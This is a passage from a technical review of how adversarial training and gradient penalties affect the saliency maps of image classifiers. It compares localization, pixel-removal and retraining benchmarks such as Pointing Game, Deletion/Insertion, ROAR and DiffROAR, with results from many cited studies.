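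These results are suggestive at most because few people took part, and the study included no adversarially trained network. It also measured the legibility of altered images, which combine many gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed pictures of the gradient maps themselves but said they could make no quantitative claim about them.

### Scaling the penalty to ImageNet

Double backpropagation is slow on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient's length from two values of the loss. With $d$ for the gradient's direction, scaled to length 1, and a small step $h$,

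$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Training computes $d$ first and then holds it fixed, so the method takes two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. Because the formula uses the loss at a point a short distance from the image, it also penalizes some of the curvature that the exact gradient does not capture.

On CIFAR-10, their strongest penalty for L-infinity attacks gave 91.0% clean accuracy and 41.3% accuracy under the best of four attacks at a budget of 8/255. PGD training at that budget gave 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% under attack, but took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2. Under attacks at 2/255, the penalty gave 81.5% accuracy and the same PGD-trained network gave 77.1%, although PGD training at 2/255 reached 83.2%.

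Their ImageNet network took about 34 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 for a standard one. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 89.7% of clean images, but for only 47.2% of images attacked at a budget of 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. They trained it with the L2 penalty, which doesn't match an L-infinity attack, and they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison. Their claim to be competitive with adversarial training therefore rests on CIFAR-10.

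Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer on ImageNet. They started from a standard Swin-B transformer, penalized the unsquared L1 norm of the gradient using double backpropagation, and compared the result with three-step PGD training at 4/255. The last three columns of the table give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Seconds per batch | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
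| Standard | 0.75 | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD | 2.94 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 with 63% of the computation. Its shortfall grows from 0.42 points to 1.18 and then 4.54 with each doubling of the perturbation budget. The expansion predicts this growth, but some of it may come from training the PGD network only at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss along the path from clean images to attacked ones. The penalized network had a lower loss than the PGD network very close to the clean image, but a higher loss further out, where its curvature rose sharply.

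They trace the earlier failures largely to ReLU. With ReLU units, a ResNet-50 trained with this penalty had 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% accuracy under attack. With GELU, a smooth alternative, the same recipe gave 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% from PGD training. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, so following the penalty's derivatives is not guaranteed to reduce it. Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks, perhaps because their penalties were weaker and the second point where they compute the loss can lie across a border.

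The penalized transformer's saliency maps also resembled those of the adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of each map with the logarithm of the strength of the image's edges. The average correlation was +0.56 for both robust networks and −0.45 for the standard network, whose largest gradients lay in flat areas of the image. The penalty depends only on the size of the gradients, so the training objective did not directly reward concentrating them on edges.

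### Training the gradient to look right

Other researchers reversed the experiment. They trained gradients to match a target picture and then measured robustness.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to the loss. One rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of the correct class's logit and a target map $I(x)$, and the other penalizes the gradient's length:

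$$L-\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_x z_y,\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2$$

They got their best results with target maps from a network that had already been adversarially trained. They made the maps with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies of each image, and set the weak values to zero.

Their controls indicate that the arrangement of pixels in the target map contributes to robustness beyond the effect of small gradients. Under an L-infinity attack of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on these maps was 46.6% accurate. Accuracy was 29.2% when the pixels of each target map were shuffled, and 32.3% when training used no target map and instead penalized the gradients of all the logits. All three networks had about 85.5% clean accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell as Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the pixels, even though the gradients were getting smaller.

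However, that contribution may come from the robust network that supplied the maps. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) uses input gradients to pass robustness from one network to another. Noack and colleagues reply that averaged maps, which look clearer, worked better than the same network's raw gradients. But averaging over noisy copies also collects information about how the robust network behaves around each image, so the improvement doesn't rule out this explanation.

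Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the problem by using targets that involve no robust network. They trained the gradient of every class's logit, using only the cosine term and no penalty on length. Their simplest target points from the training image $x$ towards a representative $r_k$ of class $k$, such as the average image of the class or one arbitrary example. Their best target comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate the direction from a noisy image $x_t$ towards real images in general or towards those of class $k$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two directions is the gradient an ideal classifier would have:

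$$\nabla\log p(k\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer's class gradients to align with a map of edge strength in the photograph, again without penalizing the gradients' length. The next table compares the three approaches with PGD training, listing the trained-gradient network's figure first in each pair.

| Target | Data and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
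|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network's maps (Noack and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 320/255 | 79.0% / 76.0% | 12.4% / 58.3% |
| Robust network's maps (Noack and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 79.0% / 76.0% | 18.8% / 38.4% |
| Diffusion gradients (Ganz and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.6% / 86.8% | 55.4% / 60.8% |
| Diffusion gradients (Ganz and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 78.6% / 82.5% | 24.0% / 37.6% |
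| Image edges (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 56.2% |

Noack and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, and the other two teams used AutoAttack. Noack and colleagues trained their PGD network against L2 attacks in both rows, while Ganz and colleagues used the same norm for training as for the attack.

Ganz and colleagues' method beat PGD training in some settings where PGD training does poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, their network was 66.0% accurate under an L2 attack of 0.5, compared with 46.3% for the better of two PGD networks. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.0% with their method and 43.0% with PGD training. The PGD baselines are weak here (55% clean accuracy on STL), so these results show more about adversarial training with little data than about the general limits of adversarial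 training.

Even one arbitrary image per class as the target gave 46.6% under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, and a little algebra suggests why. If the gradient of each logit were exactly $r_k-x$, the difference between two logits would be

$$z_k(x)-z_j(x)=\langle r_k-r_j,\,x\rangle+\text{constant},$$

which is linear in the pixels and has no curvature for an attacker to exploit. Real networks match these targets only roughly, and a truly linear classifier would do far worse on CIFAR-10. Still, part of the robustness may come from the smooth classifier implied by the targets, whether or not the gradients look like anything to a person.

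### Keeping the explanation stable

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to keep their interpretation maps the same under attack. They used class activation maps, which add up the last convolutional layer's channels, each multiplied by its weight for the class. For an input $x$ and class $k$, the entries of the map $I(x,k)$ sum to the class's score $f_k(x)$, up to a scaling factor.

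This property links the map to the label. Suppose an attack turns image $x$ with label $y$ into $x'$ with label $y'$. The entries of a map must change by at least as much in total as the score they sum to. The score for $y$ must also end up no higher than the score for $y'$, so the two scores together have to move by at least the original gap between them. Hence

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

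If the two maps change by less than this, the attack has failed. Boopathy and colleagues report that training on this principle outperforms adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet, particularly against large perturbations. The inequality would still hold if someone shuffled the entries of every map in the same way, so it links robustness only to the stability of explanations, not to their legibility.

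A stable map can still highlight the wrong thing. That is the starting point of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, who combine adversarial training with guidance about where the network should look. Their method uses Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map that weights a layer's channels by their average gradient. The training loss has four parts:

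- the ordinary classification loss
- a penalty on changes in the prediction and the heat map between a clean image and its PGD version
- a penalty on differences between the heat map and a mask of the region that should matter
- a regularizer that uses blends of training images

They tested on eight datasets derived from two benchmarks in which images change in style or contain misleading cues. Besides clean and adversarial accuracy, they measured comprehensiveness (how much the prediction worsens without the highlighted region) and sufficiency (how well it holds up with that region alone). They report a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy over competitive baselines and better explanations, with 16% more training time. Both explanation metrics depend on the network's response to cut-up images, which are unlike ordinary training data. But these metrics do test the network's behaviour, whereas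 the training directly rewarded agreement with the mask.

### Maps that were training targets

An input gradient trained to resemble a target still gives the network's exact response to tiny changes in the pixels. But the resemblance is no longer evidence that the network learned a sensible way of classifying on its own, because it may only mean that the optimization worked.

Before training the signed gradient to match edges, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried training the saliency map, which takes the largest absolute gradient at each pixel. The map came to match the edges, but the network was not robust. The gradient's sign was flipping rapidly from pixel to pixel, and taking absolute values hid this, so anyone who saw only the saliency map would have thought the network had improved.

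Their successful version may allow a milder shortcut. It uses the same edge map as the target for every class, so a network could match it using only the part of the gradient that all the logits share, which doesn't affect the probabilities. In the edge-trained network, the saliency map of the target logit has a correlation of +0.61 with edges, but the gradient of the loss, which lacks the shared part, has a correlation of only +0.39. In the networks trained with PGD or the gradient penalty, the two correlations are almost equal. Some of the trained structure may therefore not affect classification, although the 35.0% accuracy under attack shows that the training also changed the classifier. Ganz and colleagues use targets that differ between classes, so a network can't match them with the shared part alone.

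How much a gradient map can still reveal depends on which property of the gradient was trained. A penalty on the gradient's length does not constrain how the gradient is arranged across the image, so the edges in the penalized transformer's maps are still informative. When training does constrain the arrangement, evidence has to come from something the training did not reward, such as accuracy under an attack or the effect of changing part of the image.

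The same caution applies to the input-gradient penalties that *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) uses to make networks predict for specified reasons. Suppose the penalty covers the background of each photograph, and a network checks whether the background's average brightness is above 0.5. If the average is 0.8, a tiny change to any background pixel has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and the penalty is satisfied. But replacing the background with a dark one could still change the label.

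## Scoring saliency maps by object location and pixel removal

A few selected pictures can show that gradients look cleaner on robust networks, but not how often they do or whether other kinds of saliency map also improve. Researchers therefore also use automatic scores. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied four such scores to nine attribution methods on standard and robust ImageNet networks. Two measure how well a map locates the object in the photograph, and the other two measure how removing or restoring the highlighted pixels changes the network's output.

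### Three families of attribution method

Gradient-based methods start from the input gradient of a class score. The plain gradient is misleading where the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises by 2 per unit of a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the whole score comes from that pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all zeros, to the actual image $x$, and multiplies by the difference between them:

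$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 2 for five eighths of the path, so its average is 1.25, and multiplying by 0.8 gives the full score of 1. With a zero baseline, the average gradient is multiplied by the image itself, which copies some of the photograph into the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, describe the image in such a product as a smoothing filter that doesn't depend on the model.

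SHAP, which also uses gradients in this comparison, approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. A pixel's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible combination of the other pixels, which is impossible to compute exactly for a photograph. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (Boychev, 2023) explains the usual approximation, which averages gradients at random points between the image and randomly chosen baseline images from the dataset.

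The second family consists of class activation maps (CAM), which use the network's class weights, and Grad-CAM, which uses average gradients instead. Unlike Grad-CAM, CAM needs a particular pooling layer just before the output. On ResNet-50, which has that layer, the two methods give the same map apart from scale and the treatment of negative values. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so the enlarged map is a smooth blob whether or not the pixel gradients are noisy.

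Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, greys out random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the patches that remain. Meaningful Perturbation uses optimization to find the smallest region that sharply lowers the score when blurred. Extremal Perturbation runs a similar search for several fixed region sizes and combines the results. These methods can be slow. Nourelahi and colleagues measured about 32 seconds per image for Extremal Perturbation, compared with 0.034 seconds for Grad-CAM.

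### What the four scores assume

The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the main object. Weakly supervised localization is stricter. It draws a second box around the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The map passes if this ratio exceeds 0.5, so a box with the right size and vertical position can be shifted sideways by just under a third of its width and still pass.

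Both scores assume that the network classifies the photograph using the object. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly, while a map that outlined the boat would score well and hide the classifier's reliance on water. A good localization score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the object, which is one of the things people use saliency maps to find out.

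A map can also score well on localization without containing any information about the network, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Nourelahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Gaussian blob reached about 52% on weakly supervised localization across ImageNet. They therefore left out images with more than one object box or with a box covering more than half the picture.

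Deletion and Insertion score a saliency map without bounding boxes. Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a few at a time, and plots the probability of the class after each step. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an all-zero image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Nourelahi and colleagues changed 448 pixels per step, which takes 112 steps for a 224 by 224 image.

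These scores test the network's own behaviour, but they treat pixels as independent and treat a pixel set to zero, which appears grey, as carrying no information. A photograph with scattered grey dots is unlike the training images, so the probability may fall because the dots disrupt the network's prediction, even if the missing pixels carried little evidence. Adversarial training changes how a network reacts to unusual pixel patterns, so this problem matters more when comparing robust with standard networks than when comparing two maps of one network.

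### Only gradient maps locate objects better

Nourelahi and colleagues used five architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), each in a standard and a robust version, plus two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. For each architecture, the main comparison used 2,000 validation images that both versions classified correctly. They tuned the perturbation methods separately for every network, because the best settings for a standard network may not suit a robust one.

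The table averages their scores over the five architectures, or over three for CAM, which doesn't run on AlexNet or MobileNet. Each pair gives the percentage of maps that pass, first for the standard networks and then for the adversarially trained ones.

| Family | Method | Pointing Game, standard / robust | Weakly supervised localization, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Plain gradient | 72.5 / 84.2 | 42.2 / 51.9 |
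| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | 79.2 / 85.3 | 44.1 / 45.8 |
| Gradient | SHAP | 78.6 / 85.2 | 39.3 / 45.9 |
| Class activation | CAM | 90.9 / 89.4 | 66.7 / 68.5 |
| Class activation | Grad-CAM | 85.2 / 85.5 | 62.1 / 62.5 |
| Perturbation | RISE | 91.8 / 91.1 | 50.9 / 62.6 |
| Perturbation | LIME | 79.5 / 76.5 | 45.9 / 45.1 |
| Perturbation | Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 / 67.5 | 33.8 / 29.4 |
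| Perturbation | Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 / 88.6 | 60.6 / 57.5 |

Gradient-based methods scored significantly better on robust networks on both localization measures (p below 0.003). The other two families of methods showed no significant difference. The plain gradient improved most, and its Pointing Game score on ResNet-50 rose from 64.5% to 86.2%. On AlexNet, however, Integrated Gradients and SHAP located objects slightly worse for the robust version in the Pointing Game, and about 7 points worse on the stricter score.

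RISE is another exception to the summary. Its weakly supervised localization score was almost 12 points higher on robust networks than on standard ones, with a gain in all five architectures, while the other three perturbation methods scored lower on robust networks. Tuning may explain the gain. The best mask grids for RISE had 6 or 7 cells per side on standard networks but 3 or 4 on robust ones, and coarser masks produce broader blobs that may fill an object's box better. The gain vanished on a random sample of 2,000 images that included misclassified ones, where RISE averaged 43.1% on standard networks and 42.1% on robust ones. On that sample, the perturbation methods as a group scored higher on standard networks, probably because robust networks misclassify more images, so more of their maps explain a wrong or doubtful answer.

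If adversarial training had made the networks rely much more on the object, all three families of methods should have scored higher. Grad-CAM's averages hardly changed, although it had much room to improve on the stricter score. More likely, the networks' evidence stayed in much the same place, and pixel gradients became a better guide to where it is. Grad-CAM is too coarse to confirm this, since it can't distinguish a network that uses an animal's outline from one that uses its fur.

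For someone who only needs to locate the evidence, changing the tool works better than changing the network. Replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the robust one raises the plain gradient's Pointing Game score to 86.2% but lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. Using Grad-CAM on the standard network gives 92.0% with no loss of accuracy. Across all four scores and ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE tied for first place, with Extremal Perturbation close behind. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM because it is also about 250 times faster than RISE.

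The two ResNet-50 networks trained on both clean and adversarial images used AdvProp, one with a single attack step per image and the other with five. Both had slightly better clean accuracy than the standard network (77.3% and 77.0%, compared with 76.2%). Averaged over eight methods, weakly supervised localization was 46.1% for the standard network, 50.1% and 48.1% for the AdvProp networks, and 53.3% for the robust network. AdvProp gives part of the improvement without the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't outperform ordinary adversarial training on these scores.

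Two of the AdvProp results look doubtful. On the five-step network, Grad-CAM scored only 58.8% in the Pointing Game, while CAM scored 91.1%. The two methods should give nearly the same maps on a ResNet-50, so something probably went wrong in the computation. The AdvProp networks also reached 69.0% and 73.6% accuracy under attack, about twice the robust network's 36.1%. Nourelahi and colleagues give results only for a seven-step PGD attack, and accuracies this high would need confirming with a stronger attack.

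### Confidence distorts Deletion and Insertion

For every family of method, robust networks scored better than standard ones on Deletion but worse on Insertion. Both differences were statistically significant (p below 0.002), but they can't both reflect the quality of the maps.

The explanation lies in the starting point of the curve. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the first value of a Deletion curve as the model's output on the untouched image. For correctly classified images, that output averages 0.89 on the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 on the robust one. Suppose the maps of both networks rank the pixels equally well, so that each curve encloses an area of 0.3 times its starting confidence. The Deletion scores are then

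$$0.3\times0.56=0.168\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times0.89=0.267 .$$

Lower Deletion scores are better, so the robust network appears to have much better maps. An Insertion curve ends at the network's confidence on the full image, which is where the Deletion curve starts. If the area under each network's Insertion curve is 0.8 times that confidence, the robust network scores 0.448 and the standard network scores 0.712. Higher Insertion scores are better, so the standard network now appears to have the better maps.

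Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score. Across individual images, the correlation between confidence and Deletion score was 0.78. Insertion and Deletion scores also correlated with each other at 0.86. Because a high score is good on Insertion but bad on Deletion, a map that did well on one usually did badly on the other. They advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

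Dividing each network's average score by its average confidence gives a rough correction. In the table, the standard network again comes first in each pair.

| Architecture | Confidence | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion ÷ confidence | Deletion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.07 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
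| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.08 |

The correction reverses the Insertion result in all five architectures, so that robust networks score better. It also shrinks most of the Deletion differences, though robust networks still score better in four architectures. These scores don't establish that robust networks have better maps, because a ratio of averages is a crude correction and a network that recognizes objects from a few scattered pixels would do well on Insertion with almost any map. Separating the map's quality from the network's effect on the score requires a baseline, such as the score for deleting pixels in random order.

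*EvalAttAI* (2023) uses such a baseline, scaling the results so that a random map always scores one. This makes networks easier to compare, but it can't change which method ranks first on a given network. On a standard ResNet, a robust ResNet and a Bayesian network, methods that ranked best on Deletion could still rank worst on Insertion.

The same problem has since appeared in other settings. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that competent deepfake detectors give probabilities close to 1, and that an initial Deletion analysis ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure. The paper replaces Deletion with a test that divides each image into 64 patches, removes one patch at a time and computes the rank correlation between a patch's importance on the map and the resulting change in probability. Multiplying all the changes by the same factor doesn't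 affect this correlation, so a detector's overall confidence matters far less. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) also uses a correlation score to compare networks.

Subtracting one area from the other, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does, would not remove the problem. In the example, Insertion minus Deletion is 0.28 for the robust network and 0.445 for the standard one, although the rankings are equally good. The problem matters less when comparing attribution methods, as that paper does, because every method can be tested on the same networks. For the same reason, Nourelahi and colleagues' ranking of methods is more reliable than their comparison of networks on these two scores.

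Pixel removal is unreliable even for ranking saliency methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that Deletion, Insertion and related tests often produce different rankings, and attributes this to altered images that differ from the training data. Tests that retrain the network after removing pixels, or that plant a feature of known importance, address this problem more directly.

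### Steadier maps on robust networks

Many attribution methods have settings that the user picks more or less arbitrarily, and a map that changes with the random seed is hard to trust. Bansal and colleagues varied these settings on standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, using 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. They compared the resulting maps using three similarity measures, including SSIM, which equals 1 when two images have identical structure.

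The plain gradient has no settings to vary, so they added random noise to the photograph instead and compared the gradients before and after. The average rank correlation between the two gradients was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the standard ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the standard networks' average must have been below about 0.03, which means their gradient maps with and without noise were almost unrelated.

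Average SSIM when the other settings changed was as follows.

| Method and changed setting | GoogLeNet, standard / robust | ResNet-50, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.95 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.67 |
| Sliding patch, patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.69 |

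SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, which both use gradients, became much more stable on the robust networks. Meaningful Perturbation also converged in about 10 steps on these networks, compared with the default setting of 300. LIME's improvement was not consistent across the other two similarity measures. The sliding patch, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in probability, was less stable on the robust ResNet-50. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects a network against small changes to individual pixels but not against the removal of whole patches, which would explain why gradient methods benefit and the others mostly don't.

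Steadier maps were not always more accurate. With SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, the average localization error was 0.263 for the standard network and 0.257 for the robust one. On GoogLeNet, the robust network was slightly worse. When the number of noisy copies changed, the error varied only about half as much on the robust networks as on the standard ones. Averaging over noisy copies seems to give a standard network much of the improvement in localization that adversarial training gives to the plain gradient.

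A user who compares smoothed maps could wrongly conclude that two networks work alike. As Bansal and colleagues averaged over more copies, the standard network's map looked more like the plain gradient of the robust network, with an SSIM up to 1.4 times higher. Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive signals flow back through the network, also raised the similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. Neither method changed the networks, and the standard one was still almost defenceless against attacks.

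### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, repeated the comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks using ROAD, a different pixel-removal test. ROAD fills the removed pixels with values estimated from neighbouring ones and tracks accuracy instead of probability. The study used only images that all its networks classified correctly, so every accuracy curve starts at 100%. Higher ROAD scores are better.

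| Dataset | Plain gradient, standard / robust | Integrated Gradients, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.40 |

The plain gradient improved a lot at locating objects but barely improved on pixel removal. Integrated Gradients improved on two of the three datasets, though those gains may come partly from lower confidence, since a less confident network's answer is easier to change. The ImageNette network was also a weak test of robustness because its accuracy under attack was only 12.2%.

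Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training made maps worse on one measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in a map by the change in the network's logits. The measure worsened on all three datasets (on CIFAR-10, from 2.33 to 2.55 for the plain gradient, where lower is better). They interpret this to mean that the maps fluctuate while the output stays nearly constant. However, adversarial training is designed to hold the output steady, and dividing by a smaller change in the logits can raise the measure even if the map is no less stable than before.

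In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps on a five-point scale. They rated the maps' sufficiency for understanding a decision at 2.08 for standard networks and 2.99 for robust ones, and their own trust in the classification at 2.02 and 3.08. The clearer maps thus led students to trust the robust networks more, although these were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the standard ones on both datasets. The study didn't test whether the maps helped anyone predict a network's answers or find its mistakes.

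All of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, raise new problems for the scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that KernelSHAP, which assigns one value to each large patch, had the highest Pointing Game score on a transformer, 96.1%. A patch counts as a hit if even one of its pixels is inside the object, so the score favored coarse maps.

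*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested ResNet-50 alongside seven transformers and hybrid networks and found that some methods had perfect Pointing Game scores. When maps were scored by how much of them fell within the object's exact outline, instead of using boxes, those methods scored about 0.5 and no method exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM's lead largely disappeared, and a gradient method did about as well or better. Nourelahi and colleagues' advice to prefer Grad-CAM may therefore depend partly on their use of boxes.

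Transformers also have their own attribution methods built from attention maps, and five of these methods appear in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparison of robust and standard vision transformers on the four scores. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer had gradients that followed edges, so gradient maps could plausibly localize objects better on robust transformers, but the attention-based methods could behave quite differently.

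## Testing saliency maps against a known answer

Blanking out pixels can lower a network's accuracy simply because the altered photographs are unlike its training images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network failed because they were unfamiliar.

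### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test that trains a new network on the altered images, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It has four steps.

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (30% of them, say) with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from random weights on the altered training images.
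4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map, and a random ranking of the pixels serves as the baseline. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on synthetic data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They removed the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

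On three photograph datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. The networks tested were standard ones, which raised the question of whether the gradients of robust networks would do better.

### The first retraining scores for robust networks

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many perturbation budgets. It scored each network's loss gradient with ROAR and with its reverse, keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels and gives higher scores to maps that preserve accuracy. Each score is the area between the map's accuracy curve and the curve for a random ranking. The curves come from retraining at five removal levels between 10% and 90%.

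Both scores rose with the training budget, except the keep-and-retrain score for the plain gradient of networks trained against L2 attacks. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave better scores than the gradient alone.

Clean accuracy fell as the budget grew, so better gradient scores almost always came with lower accuracy, apart from the same L2 exception. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is not a perfect way to get interpretable gradients, since it reduces accuracy. Their standard network was only 73.6% accurate, so we can infer little about modern networks from the exact size of this trade-off.

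They also tried to measure whether robust gradients stay closer to the manifold of plausible images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction as the distance to the manifold. Adversarial examples made for robust networks were closer to the manifold than those made for standard networks, and larger training budgets brought them closer still. This is indirect evidence about gradients, because each adversarial example came from 40 steps of PGD. Autoencoders reproduce static poorly, so this distance may partly reflect how much static the attack added.

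*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measured the fraction of the gradient that pointed along the manifold and found 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for one trained against L2 attacks. This supports Kim and colleagues' claim, though any such number depends on how well the researchers approximated the manifold.

Their explanation of the effect is less well supported. They conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They demonstrated this with points in a plane, but later critics cited a proof that the corresponding claim fails in more than two dimensions.

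### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) argued in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that ROAR alone can't show whether high-ranked pixels matter more than low-ranked ones, because it never compares the two. Their test, DiffROAR, compares them directly.

1. Train a standard or robust network and rank each image's pixels by the absolute value of the input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero.
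3. Make a second copy that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent.
4. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

In symbols, for a ranking $\mathcal A$ and architecture $M$,

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal A,k)=\mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal A_k^{\mathrm{top}})-\mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal A_k^{\mathrm{bot}}),$$

where PredPower is the best accuracy the architecture can reach on the masked images. If the new networks reach 60% on the top pixels and 45% on the bottom ones, the score is 15 points. A random ranking averages zero, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

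Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting. ImageNet-10 is a version of ImageNet with 80,000 images in ten broad classes. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers.

| Dataset | Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | Near zero for most $k$ | Positive |
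| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
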